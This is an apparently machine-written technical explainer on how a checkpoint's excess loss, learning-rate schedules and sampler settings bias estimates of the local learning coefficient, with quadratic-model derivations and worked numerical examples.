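# How the learning rate and its schedule affect estimates of the local learning coefficient

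## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated from a checkpoint

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that describes the shape of a neural network's loss around one setting of its weights. The lower the LLC, the more ways there are to change the weights slightly while leaving the loss almost the same. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings compute the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the local version of the quantity and a way to estimate it in large networks. Researchers have since applied the estimator to copies of a network saved at intervals during training, and *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues,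 2024) used the resulting curves to divide training into stages.

If the estimate changes between two of these copies, training may have moved the network to a different kind of solution, with a differently shaped loss around it. Or the solution may be the same, with the weights sitting higher or lower on the side of the surrounding valley in the loss. The optimizer's step size affects how high they sit, and large training runs usually change the step size on a fixed schedule. So if the curve of estimates bends just as the schedule enters a new phase, the bend could reflect a change in the solution or only in the position of the weights.

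The loss measures how badly the network predicts, averaged over examples. A local minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss. Each step uses the gradient of the loss on a minibatch (a small random batch of the data) and is multiplied by the learning rate. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment of training. In a common schedule, the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak (the warmup), stays there (the stable phase), and then falls, usually near the end of the run (the decay phase). Some schedules skip the stable phase and start to decay right after the warmup.

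### Counting the weights that do almost as well

Take a local minimum w* of the population loss L, which is the average loss over the whole distribution that the data come from. Draw a ball around w* small enough that no point in it has a lower loss. Now pick a tolerance ε and ask how much of the ball has a loss within ε of the minimum. Call that volume V(ε). As the tolerance goes to zero the volume shrinks, and Watanabe's theory gives the form of the shrinking:

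V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant c does not depend on ε, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the simplest cases, m is 1 and the logarithm drops out.

With a single weight w and the loss w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller makes the interval for w² 100 times shorter, but the interval for w⁴ only 10 times shorter. A weight that the network does not use has no effect on the loss, so its interval never shrinks and it contributes 0 to λ. In singular learning theory, such flat or nearly flat directions are called degenerate, and a lower λ means more degeneracy.

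When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the terms' λ values add. Hoogland and colleagues give the example w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, for which λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A network with d weights and a quadratic bowl around its minimum has λ = d/2, half the parameter count, which is why people sometimes describe the LLC as an effective number of parameters. The values don't add for products, so w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4. The loss w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ has λ = 1/2, but every second derivative of both losses is zero at the origin, so no measure built on second derivatives at that point can distinguish them. The logarithm in the formula appears in cases like w₁²w₂², where λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

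Steepness, however, does not affect λ. Multiplying w² by 100 shrinks the interval to 0.2ε^(1/2), which makes the valley ten times narrower, but it still narrows with ε at the same rate. The factor of 100 changes only the constant c. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which w₁² + w₂² and 2w₁² + w₂² both have an LLC of 1. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues advise against the common description of the LLC as a measure of how broad a basin is. If training moves a network from a gentle quadratic valley to a steep one, and no direction becomes flat or stops being flat, the true LLC does not change.

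Lau and colleagues prove more generally that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates near the minimum leaves λ unchanged. They also interpret λ, when the tolerance is small, as the number of extra bits needed to specify a set of weights with half the error. A single quadratic direction requires half a bit.

### From the free energy to an estimator

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The way around the problem starts from a quantity that Bayesian statisticians already had, the free energy of a neighbourhood B of the minimum:

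F_n = −log ∫_B exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

Here L_n is the empirical loss, the average over n actual examples, and φ is a prior over the weights, which matters little as n grows. The link to volume takes one step. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute next to nothing to the integral, so the integral is roughly exp(−n L_n(w*)) times V(1/n). Put the volume law in for V(1/n), take minus the logarithm, and the result is the local free energy formula:

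F_n ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n

(This shortcut ignores the random difference between L_n and L, which Watanabe's proof accounts for.) The LLC is therefore the coefficient of log n. Solving for it requires F_n, which is as hard to compute as the volume.

An average turns out to be enough. Watanabe showed in 2013 that one can draw weights at random with probability proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβ L_n(w)), where β is an inverse temperature equal to 1/log n, and that n times their average loss has the same leading terms as the free energy. Subtract n L_n(w*), divide by log n, and what remains is an estimate of λ:

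λ̂ = nβ ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) )

Lau and colleagues made this local. Where the theory has a ball with a hard edge, they use a soft quadratic pull towards w*, so that the sampler draws from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|² )

The localization strength γ sets how strong the pull toward w* is. Since n and β appear only as a product, we write t for nβ and call it the sampling scale. L_n(w*) is the reference loss. The estimate is t times the average rise in loss above this reference when the weights are perturbed around w*.

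The small examples show why this gives the right exponent. If the loss is a·w² for some positive a, and the pull is ignored, the samples follow a bell curve on which the average of w² is 1/(2ta). Their average loss is then 1/(2t), and multiplying by t gives 1/2, whatever a is. A larger a raises the loss at any given distance from the minimum, but it also keeps the samples closer to the minimum, and the two effects cancel. The same calculation gives 1/4 for w⁴ and 0 for an unused weight. The cancellation is less exact when the multiplicity is above 1. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) points out that for the loss w₁²w₂², the value to expect is still below 1/2 at t = 10,000.

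Hitchcock and Hoogland restate Watanabe's theorem that, with a hard-edged neighbourhood and under the technical assumptions of singular learning theory, the estimator is unbiased in the limit of large n. For the practical version, which uses the soft pull instead, Lau and colleagues show that the leading terms still have the right form. They only conjecture that the coefficient of log n is the LLC, under conditions on γ that they leave to later work.

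The estimates have been tested on deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. These are among the few deep models with known exact values, which Miki Aoyagi derived. On such networks with up to 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues found that the estimates closely tracked the exact values, both at minima they constructed and at weights found by ordinary training (50,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01). This supports using the estimates at the end of a successful run, but it is weaker evidence for checkpoints from the middle of one. Ordinary networks have no exact values to compare with, and Lau and colleagues recommend reading their estimates relative to one another, with everything else held fixed.

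### One run, from the saved weights to a number

The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which looks like ordinary minibatch training with Gaussian noise added to every step. Lau and colleagues print the update as

Δw_t = (ε/2) [ (βn/m) Σ ∇ log p(y | x, w_t) + γ (w* − w_t) ] + N(0, ε)

In this line, ε is the sampler's step size, m is the number of examples in the minibatch, and the subscript t counts steps. These are unrelated to the tolerance, the multiplicity and the sampling scale. The sum runs over the minibatch. Because the loss is minus the log probability of the right answer, the gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss. The second term in the brackets pulls the weights back towards w*, and the last term is fresh Gaussian noise with variance ε in every coordinate.

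A run begins when the researcher loads the checkpoint's weights into the model. Those weights are the sampler's starting point, the point it is pulled back towards, and the point at which one measures the reference loss, so changing the checkpoint changes all three.

The pseudocode of Lau and colleagues evaluates the reference loss on the whole dataset. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead use the loss on the sampler's first minibatch, and the older sampling function in *devinterp.slt*, a package in a software library from the research organisation Timaeus, averages over as many minibatches as there are sampling chains (ten by default). These shortcuts save computation, but t multiplies any error in the reference loss. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, β = 1/log n gives a t of about 4,600, so an error of 0.01 in the reference loss moves the estimate by 46. At t = 30, the same error moves it by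 0.3.

To sample, the program draws a minibatch, computes the loss on it and records that loss. It then computes the gradient, takes the step, adds the noise, and repeats. The program records the minibatch loss because it already needs it for the gradient, and a pass over the full dataset at every step would take far too much computation. If the chain starts at a minimum, the recorded loss rises at first, as the noise pushes the weights away from the minimum, and then levels off where the noise and the downhill drift balance. The researcher discards the initial rise, called the burn-in. To compare LLC estimates for ResNet18, an image classifier, across learning rates, Lau and colleagues ran chains of 3,000 steps and kept only the last tenth.

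The estimate is the average of the remaining recorded losses minus the reference loss, all multiplied by t. For example, if the checkpoint's loss is 3.0, the sampler's average loss is 3.4 and t is 30, the estimate is 12.

Most researchers run several chains from the same weights with different noise and average the results. For a language model of about 3 million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. For a small transformer that learned linear regression, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and dropped the first 1,000. In the current version of the Timaeus library, the whole procedure is one function call, and the example in DevInterp's *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability* uses four chains, 200 draws, a step size of 0.001 and t = 30. These settings affect the estimate, sometimes strongly. Researchers don't reuse the sampled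 weights after computing the estimate, and they run new chains for the next checkpoint.

### What the procedure requires, and what it leaves out

The definition of λ requires w* to be a local minimum. If some part of the ball has a lower loss than its centre, that part satisfies every tolerance, so V(ε) does not shrink to zero with ε and the volume law gives no exponent. Lau and colleagues therefore begin their definition of the estimator by assuming a local minimum. For the link to the free energy, they also assume that w* is at least as degenerate as any nearby point with the same loss.

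The formula can be computed anywhere in weight space, whether or not the checkpoint is a local minimum, because it needs only the loss at the checkpoint and an average loss around it. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are typically not minima of the population loss, but they apply the estimator anyway and get stable values provided that the localization is strong enough. They regard it as an open problem why the estimator works far from any minimum, since one would expect the sampler to move away to lower loss. Cai argues that away from a minimum the formula returns a response of the loss at some finite scale, which should not be called an estimate of the LLC. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise interprets the result as an LLC only near a local minimum. In common usage, "LLC estimate" means whatever number the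 procedure returns at a checkpoint, which is harmless as long as nobody takes the name as evidence that the checkpoint was near a minimum.

The procedure also leaves out the optimizer's state. Momentum methods keep a running average of recent gradients. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also keeps a running average of the squared gradients (the second-moment buffer), which it uses to set a separate step size for each weight. Resuming training exactly where it stopped requires these buffers as well as the weights.

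The LLC estimator takes only the weights from a checkpoint. The pseudocode of Lau and colleagues takes as inputs the starting weights, γ, the step size, the number of steps, the batch size, the dataset and the likelihood function. The sampler in Timaeus' *devinterp.optim package* also starts from the model's parameters alone, and its step size is set separately, with no schedule. Some samplers keep buffers like Adam's, and Hitchcock and Hoogland tested two of them. These samplers initialize their buffers to fixed values, with ones for the squared gradients and, where there is a momentum term, zeros for the mean gradient, so they don't use anything the training optimizer had accumulated.

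The training learning rate can affect the estimate only through the checkpoint's weights. It influences which solution the run reaches and how close the checkpoint is to the bottom of the loss valley. Two checkpoints with identical weights therefore get the same estimate, up to sampling noise, when the data and sampler settings are the same, even if one was saved at the peak learning rate and the other after the learning rate had decayed to almost zero.

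## What the estimator returns when the checkpoint is not a minimum

When the checkpoint is a minimum and the sampler stays nearby, the sampler's average loss cannot fall below the checkpoint's. If the checkpoint is instead partway up the side of a valley, the sampler drifts downhill to points with lower loss. The estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss from the sampler's average loss, so this drift lowers the estimate. For a quadratic valley, one can calculate the reduction exactly.

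### One quadratic direction

Take a loss that depends on a single weight x:

L(x) = L₀ + (a/2)x²

The loss is quadratic in x, with curvature (second derivative) a and a minimum of L₀ at x = 0. If training leaves the checkpoint at a displacement δ from the minimum, its excess loss above L₀ is e = aδ²/2.

The sampler draws x with probability proportional to

exp( −(ta/2)x² − (γ/2)(x − δ)² )

The first term favours the bottom of the valley and the second favours the checkpoint. Expanding the second square and collecting the powers of x turns the exponent into −½(ta + γ)x² + γδx plus a constant, which is a bell curve with

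mean = γδ/(ta + γ) and variance = 1/(ta + γ)

The ratio ρ = ta/(ta + γ), which lies between 0 and 1, is the loss's share of the total pull on the sampler, and the localization supplies the rest. The mean is then (1 − ρ)δ, so on average the sampler moves a fraction ρ of the way from the checkpoint to the minimum.

The average of x² is the variance plus the square of the mean, which makes the average loss

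E[L] = L₀ + (a/2) [ 1/(ta + γ) + (1 − ρ)²δ² ]

The reference loss is L₀ + (a/2)δ². Subtract it, multiply by t, and use ta/(ta + γ) = ρ:

λ̂ = ρ/2 − (taδ²/2)(1 − (1 − ρ)²)

The first term is the estimate at the minimum, where δ = 0. The second is the amount by which the displacement lowers it. Since taδ²/2 = te and 1 − (1 − ρ)² = ρ(2 − ρ), the formula can also be written as ρ/2 − te·ρ(2 − ρ). This is the one-dimensional case of a matrix formula that Cai derives for any number of directions.

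When the localization is weak compared with the curvature, ρ is close to 1 and

λ̂ ≈ 1/2 − te

In this limit, the sampler's average loss is 1/(2t) above the minimum loss wherever the checkpoint is, so the estimate depends on the difference between that average and the checkpoint's loss. The estimate is zero if the two are equal and negative if the checkpoint's loss is higher. When the localization is very strong, ρ goes to 0 and so does the estimate, because the sampler barely moves.

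Far from any bottom, the loss may look like a plain slope with gradient g and no curvature at all. The sampler's distribution is then a bell curve centred a step of −tg/γ away from the checkpoint. Its average loss is t‖g‖²/γ lower than the checkpoint's, so the estimate is

λ̂ = −t²‖g‖²/γ

This matches the linear example in Cai, where h² stands for 1/γ. The quadratic formula also reduces to this result as a goes to zero with the slope aδ fixed at g. On a linear slope, the sampler's noise raises the loss as often as it lowers it, so the positive term disappears and only the term from the descent remains.

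### How large the shift is

When localization is weak, excess loss at the checkpoint has the same effect as an equally large error in the reference loss. An excess loss of 0.01 lowers the estimate by about 46 at t = 4,600 but by only 0.3 at t = 30.

Suppose the loss is x² (so a = 2), the checkpoint is at x = 0.1, and γ = 1. The excess loss is 0.01 and the true LLC is 1/2. At t = 4,600 the estimator returns about −46, which is obviously wrong. At t = 30 it returns 0.19, which is also wrong but more plausible. Because 0.19 is close to 1/6, the LLC of the degenerate loss w⁶, someone who saw only this estimate could conclude that the direction is degenerate when it is an ordinary quadratic.

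In a network with many steep directions, the positive terms add up to roughly half the number of those directions. At a given t, the shift depends only on the total excess loss, not on how many directions contribute to it. An excess loss of 0.01 barely changes an estimate of 50 at t = 30, but it would reduce the same estimate almost to zero at t = 4,600.

Many researchers use the smaller values of t. For example, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports estimates with t = 30 and γ = 0.01. The usual reason is that the sampler behaves better at inverse temperatures other than 1/log n, as Chen and Murfet (2025) explain in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. A smaller t also makes the estimate less sensitive to the checkpoint's height.

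### A valley floor that slopes

Removing the displacement does not necessarily make a checkpoint a minimum. Add a second weight y, along which the loss changes much more gently:

L(x, y) = L₀ + (a/2)x² + (b/2)y², with a = 2 and b = 0.001

The valley floor is the line x = 0, where the loss is lowest in the steep direction. Along this line the loss still falls slowly towards y = 0. The loss and the localization are both sums of one term per weight, so the estimate is the sum of separate contributions from each direction.

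A checkpoint on the floor at x = 0, y = 10 has no displacement and no excess loss, but the floor has a slope of 0.01 there, and the loss could still fall by 0.05 on the way to the minimum. With t = 30 and γ = 1, the steep direction contributes 0.49, as it should. In the gentle direction, ρ is only 0.03, so the positive term is 0.015 and the slope term is −0.086. The total is 0.42.

A sampler free to reach the minimum would have lowered the estimate by 1.5 (30 times 0.05) instead of 0.086. The localization prevents this by holding the sampler's average position at y = 9.7. If γ is 0.01, the average position is y = 2.5 and the sampler completes 94% of the remaining descent. The gentle direction then contributes −1.03, and the total estimate for the same checkpoint is −0.53.

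Strictly speaking, this checkpoint has no LLC, because it is not a minimum. The ideal estimate would probably be 1/2, which counts the steep direction and treats the floor as flat. With strong localization, the estimate comes close to 1/2 here. This fits what Hoogland and colleagues found, that estimates away from a minimum are stable if the localization is strong enough. Chen and Murfet offer a different explanation, that the estimates describe a simplified version of the data distribution.

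These formulas also assume that the sampler has run long enough to settle, which can take a very long time in gently curved directions. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* uses a step size of 0.00005 and runs its chains for 4,000 steps. With that step size and γ = 0.01, settling along y in this example would take on the order of a million steps. A chain that stops early completes less of the descent, so the slope term is smaller than the formula predicts.

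The gradient is also zero at a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. With b = −0.01, t = 30 and γ = 1, the formula gives ρ = −0.43, so this direction contributes −0.21 even though the gradient is zero. If the downward curvature times t exceeds γ, the localization cannot hold the sampler in place. As Cai notes, the quadratic model then has no settled distribution, and where the sampler ends up depends on the shape of the loss further out.

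### How curvature gets into the estimate

The estimate for a quadratic direction depends on the direction's curvature a, although the true LLC does not. At an exact minimum the estimator returns ρ/2, and ρ depends on a. The effect is negligible for steep directions but matters when γ is comparable to ta. The table shows the effect for t = 30 and γ = 1, where ta equals γ at a ≈ 0.033.

| Curvature a | ρ | Estimate at the minimum, ρ/2 | Share of the excess loss that counts, ρ(2 − ρ) |
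|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.49 | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 94% |
| 0.033 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 6% |

If a network has 1,000 directions with a curvature of 0.033, and further training triples that curvature to 0.1, the estimate rises from 250 to 375 although the true LLC stays at 500. At t = 4,600, the same change would raise the estimate by only about 2. A larger t therefore reduces the effect of curvature on the estimate but magnifies the effect of excess loss.

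For any number of quadratic directions, the estimate splits into three parts:

λ̂ = λ − Σ (1 − ρᵢ)/2 − t Σ eᵢ ρᵢ(2 − ρᵢ)

The sums run over the directions with nonzero curvature, and eᵢ is how far the checkpoint's loss is above the minimum along direction i. The first part, λ, is half the number of these directions. It depends only on degeneracy and falls when a direction becomes flat. The second part is the shortfall from localization and depends on the curvature. The third part comes from the checkpoint's position and includes its displacement in the curved directions and any remaining slope in the flat ones.

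A difference between two checkpoints' estimates therefore reflects a difference in λ only if the other two parts stay about the same. If training lowers a checkpoint's excess loss by 0.01 and changes nothing else, the estimate rises by 46 at t = 4,600. On a curve of estimates over training, this rise would look like a sudden increase in complexity.

### What a negative estimate proves

The estimate is negative when the sampler's average loss is below the reference loss. Measurement error aside, the sampler must then have visited points with a lower loss than the checkpoint. For example, an estimate of −40 at t = 4,600 means that the average loss at the sampled points was 0.0087 below the checkpoint's, so the checkpoint's loss is at least 0.0087 above the lowest loss the sampler reached.

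In their troubleshooting appendix, Lau and colleagues give two possible causes of a negative estimate. The checkpoint may not be near a local minimum, or it may be at one and the sampler may have moved to a region with lower loss. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026) concludes that the checkpoint was not a local minimum for networks trained to satisfy a differential equation. That doesn't quite follow, because the second cause could also make the estimate negative.

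*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports the second cause in small networks with known critical points (points where the gradient is zero). At critical points with a higher loss, a badly chosen step size could let the sampler jump to a lower-loss state, which made the estimates negative. For more careful estimates, the researchers chose the step size separately for each group of critical points with similar loss and ran ten chains per point. They discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point. This rule works at a known critical point, but it would not fix the estimate at a checkpoint on a slope. The sampler moves downhill from such a checkpoint, so a large share of the samples have a lower loss than the checkpoint, and the rule could discard every chain.

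The sampling scale also affected the estimates for the differential-equation networks. Barajas-Solano trained small networks on a heat equation and obtained estimates of about 9.5 late in training, across several batch sizes and two learning rates. Early estimates were smaller and possibly negative, because the weights had not reached a minimum. The loss in these experiments is the squared error divided by 2σ², where σ is the noise level the researcher assumes. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the effective t by 10,000, from about 23 to about 230,000. Barajas-Solano rejected σ = 0.01 because it often led to negative estimates.

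This is unsurprising given the weak-localization formula. If the estimate at the minimum is 9.5, an excess squared error of 0.41 is needed to reduce it to zero at σ = 1, but 0.00004 is enough at σ = 0.01. One of the finished networks had a total squared error of about 0.00002, so a checkpoint would not have to be much worse than that network to give a negative estimate.

A positive estimate shows only that the sampler's average loss was higher than the checkpoint's. The checkpoint may still have a large excess loss. For example, if the estimate at the bottom of the valley would be 200 and the excess loss subtracts 150, the result is 50, which looks like an ordinary estimate. In Cai's experiment with digit classifiers, the average estimate turned positive at epoch 9, but the training loss kept falling, from 0.24 to 0.016 by epoch 100. The sign changes when the positive part of the estimate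 becomes larger than the negative part, and the checkpoint can be far from a minimum both before and after that.

Leaving out negative estimates does not remove the bias. Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and diverging chains by hand in their image-classifier experiments, where such cases were too rare to change the curves. In a study with many such cases, removing only the negative estimates would leave in every checkpoint whose bias was too small to make the estimate negative.

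To avoid negative estimates, Lau and colleagues suggest a smaller step size, a shorter chain or a larger γ. They warn that the first two can leave the neighbourhood under-explored and that too large a γ overwhelms the loss gradient. In the quadratic formula, raising γ can also turn a positive estimate negative, because it multiplies the positive term by ρ but the displacement term by ρ(2 − ρ), which shrinks more slowly. With te = 0.4, for instance, a single direction gives 0.1 under weak localization but 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 at ρ = 0.5. A large enough γ brings every estimate in this model close to zero, but the estimate then carries almost no information about the landscape.

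### Degenerate directions

In the quadratic model a direction is either curved, with an LLC of 1/2, or flat, with an LLC of 0. The model is wrong for directions in between, such as w⁴. The second derivative of w⁴ is zero at the minimum, so the formula has ρ = 0 and predicts an estimate of 0. The true LLC is 1/4, and with t = 30 and γ = 1 the estimator would return about 0.235. It is therefore not safe to correct an estimate by measuring the curvature at a checkpoint and putting it into the formula.

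The effect of excess loss under weak localization is more general. By a theorem in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, which extends Watanabe's result, the average loss of samples from a small neighbourhood of a local minimum is λ/t above the minimum, to leading order. The theorem has technical conditions, but it does not require a quadratic shape. If the sampler settles around the same minimum wherever the checkpoint was, subtracting the checkpoint's loss instead of the minimum's gives

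λ̂ ≈ λ − te

In a calculation by Cai for the degenerate loss w₁²w₂², the localization is centred on the point where both weights are 0.2, with t = 10,000 and γ = 1/4. The true minimum loss is zero, and t times the average loss above it is 0.43, fairly close to the LLC of 1/2. The standard estimator would subtract the loss at the centre, 0.0016, instead of zero. Multiplied by t, this lowers the estimate by 16, to −15.6.

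Localization affects degenerate directions differently from quadratic ones. When the pull is centred exactly on the minimum of w₁²w₂², the result depends on the ratio t/γ² and approaches 1/2 only logarithmically as it grows. At t = 30, Cai's exact formula gives 0.33 for γ = 1 and 0.11 for γ = 10.

The same loss also shows why degeneracy and curvature are hard to tell apart in practice. Its minima form two lines, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0, which cross at the origin. On the line w₂ = 0, the curvature across the line is 2w₁², so it increases with distance from the crossing. The loss is at its minimum and the true LLC is 1/2 everywhere on this line, though the multiplicity is different at the crossing. Yet with t = 30 and γ = 1, the estimate is 0.33 at the crossing and close to 1/2 three units away. If a checkpoint moved along this line away from the crossing, its estimate would rise while its loss and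 LLC stayed the same.

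## How the learning rate and its schedule move a checkpoint relative to the valley floor

Many developers of large language models use a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, which has a long stable phase and a short decay phase. During the stable phase, the loss falls slowly and stays above that of a run whose learning rate declines gradually. In the decay phase it drops sharply, often ending lower than in the gradual run. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) suggest that this happens because the weights bounce between the steep sides of a valley during the stable phase, then settle near the bottom during the decay phase. If so, checkpoints from the stable phase have excess loss, which lowers their LLC estimates, and the decay phase removes most of that excess.

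### The river-valley account

The valley in this picture has steep walls and a river that runs gently downhill along its floor. Minibatch gradients are noisy, so each training step pushes the weights a random distance up the walls, and the slope pulls them back. A higher learning rate makes these random pushes larger, but it also carries the weights further downstream per step. The loss is the height of the valley floor beneath the weights plus their height above it.

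Wen and colleagues define the river as a curve on which the gradient points exactly along the flattest direction of the loss. The loss has no slope in the other directions there, so the river is a one-dimensional valley floor. They assume that the loss curves clearly more sharply in all other directions than in the flattest one, and that the river turns slowly. For their results on noisy training, they also assume a straight river, a small learning rate, and noise that acts only across the valley. Real networks probably have a valley floor with many dimensions, a case Wen and colleagues leave to future work.

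Under these assumptions, they prove that the expected loss splits into two parts. The first is the loss at a point on the river, whose distance downstream depends on the sum of all the learning rates so far. The second is a hill term, proportional to the current learning rate, the variance of the gradient noise and the number of steep directions. If the learning rate decays on a suitable schedule, the hill term shrinks in proportion.

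To look for the valley in a real model, they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 at a constant learning rate and saved checkpoints after 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights dipped in the middle, as it would if the checkpoints sat on opposite walls of the valley. In a second run, they started from the 20-billion-token checkpoint and decayed the learning rate over the next 5 billion tokens. The loss along the line from the start of that decay to its end fell smoothly, with no dip.

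Wen and colleagues suggest that the steep walls come from words that are hard to predict. In their toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and the average curvature of a city's loss depends only on how uncertain its names are. The loss is flat in the directions that correspond to predictable cities and steep in those that correspond to uncertain ones. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences from this language, decaying the learning rate improved predictions more for the uncertain cities (rank correlation 0.388), and predictions for the predictable cities were slightly worse than with a constant rate. Moving down the wall therefore also changes the network's predictions, so a change in behaviour during decay doesn't prove that the network has moved to a different valley.

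### What later studies of the decay phase found

*Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss of a 210-million-parameter transformer over a plane. One axis runs from the weights before decay to the weights after it, and the other follows ten steps of the optimizer. The plots show a valley at the start of the decay phase, a fainter one halfway through, and only a basin at the end. The optimizer's steps were almost at right angles to the direction of long-run progress, as expected if most of each step goes into bouncing across the valley.

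The valley also appears outside language models. In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) repeated the straight-line test on a 160-million-parameter language model and a 334,000-parameter image classifier, and found the same two shapes as in GPT-2. They also tested a competing explanation by Schaipp and colleagues, which derives the WSD loss curve from general bounds for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, without a river. Both networks nearly always satisfied a weak form of convexity along the path of training, so we can't tell from the shape of the loss curve which explanation is right. The difference matters little for LLC estimates, because a high learning rate leaves excess loss in a plain bowl too.

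*Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fitted loss curves with one term for the sum of the learning rates and another for the decay. A fit to runs with a cosine schedule, where the learning rate falls gradually after warmup, predicted the loss curves of WSD runs with an average error below 1%, and a fit to WSD runs also predicted the cosine curves. This is consistent with splitting the loss into progress along the valley floor and height above it, although a curve fit can't show where the weights are.

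### How far SGD strays from the floor

The size of the hill term follows from a short calculation for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). As before, take one steep direction with loss L₀ + (a/2)x². Let η be the training learning rate, and let the minibatch gradient be ax + ξ, where ξ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². One step gives

x_new = x − η(ax + ξ) = (1 − ηa)x − ηξ

The step shrinks the old displacement by a factor of 1 − ηa and adds fresh noise. If v is the variance of x, then

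v_new = (1 − ηa)²v + η²σ²

After many steps the shrinking and the noise balance, and v stops changing. Setting v_new equal to v gives

v = ησ² / (a(2 − ηa))

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves this result for Gaussian noise, along with the condition that ηa must lie between 0 and 2. Above 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the previous displacement, and the weights diverge. The average excess loss is (a/2)v, so

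e = ησ² / (2(2 − ηa)) ≈ ησ²/4 when ηa is small

The curvature has dropped out, through the same cancellation as for the SGLD sampler. With many directions, the contributions add up to η/4 times the total noise variance, which agrees with the leading term in *Understanding the Role of Momentum in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2019). (Wen and colleagues print a coefficient of 1/2 where this calculation has 1/4, although the update rule they state gives 1/4. The proportionality to η is the same.)

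The sampler's height above the minimum is 1/(2t) per quadratic direction. When the step is small, this height does not depend on the step size, because SGLD adds noise whose variance is proportional to the step size. In SGD, the learning rate η multiplies the gradient noise, so the variance of the added noise is proportional to η², and the height is ησ²/4 per quadratic direction. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) derives both heights. They are equal when the sampler has t = 2/(ησ²).

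### The predicted effect on the estimate

With weak localization, excess loss lowers the LLC estimate by t times its size, so a steep direction contributes on average

λ̂ ≈ 1/2 − tησ²/4

The table shows the effect of a tenfold cut in the learning rate for a = 2, σ² = 0.4 and γ = 1, calculated with the exact formulas.

| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical displacement (√v) | 0.105 | 0.032 |
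| Average excess loss | 0.0111 | 0.0010 |
| Average estimate at t = 30 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Average estimate at t = 4,600 | −50.6 | −4.1 |

The excess loss falls about tenfold, and the displacement falls by a factor of about √10. At t = 30, the cut brings the estimate close to the correct value of 1/2. At t = 4,600, the estimate rises by 46 but stays negative.

If the landscape is unchanged, a quadratic model predicts that the LLC estimate will, on average, rise during the decay phase and fall when the learning rate is raised. The displacement of any one checkpoint is random, but in a network with 1,000 similar steep directions, the total excess loss would typically vary by only about 4% from one checkpoint to the next.

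We can estimate the size of the effect in a real model from an experiment by Liu, Liu and colleagues in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025). They trained a small GPT-2 at a peak learning rate of 0.0006 and lowered it to different final values over the last 1,000 of 10,000 steps. Except at the lowest final rates, the validation loss was close to 3.145 + 110η, where η is the final learning rate. By this fit, the excess loss at the peak rate is 0.066, and a tenfold cut in the rate removes 0.059 of it. That cut would raise the LLC estimate by at most 1.8 at t = 30, but by up to 273 at t = 4,600. Localization would reduce both numbers. If an estimate at t = 30 rose by 50 during the decay of a similar model, most of the rise would therefore need another explanation.

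### What remains just after the decay

The formula for the spread assumes that the weights have had time to adjust to the current learning rate. If the learning rate suddenly drops, the excess loss in each direction moves from its old level to its new one as

e(k) = e_new + (e_old − e_new) exp(−2aηk)

where k counts steps and η is the new, lower rate. Liu and colleagues derive this for small ηa. The displacement shrinks over roughly 1/(ηa) steps, and the excess loss takes half as long. At η = 0.01, a direction with curvature 2 needs about 50 steps, and one with curvature 0.1 needs about 1,000. The cut in the learning rate itself slows this process, because smaller steps take longer to cover the same distance.

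Some slow directions still affect the LLC estimate. At t = 30 and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.033 needs about 3,000 steps to settle, and three quarters of its excess loss counts in the estimate. The estimate can therefore keep rising for thousands of steps if training continues at a constant low learning rate after the decay. Much flatter directions take even longer to settle, but their excess loss hardly affects the estimate.

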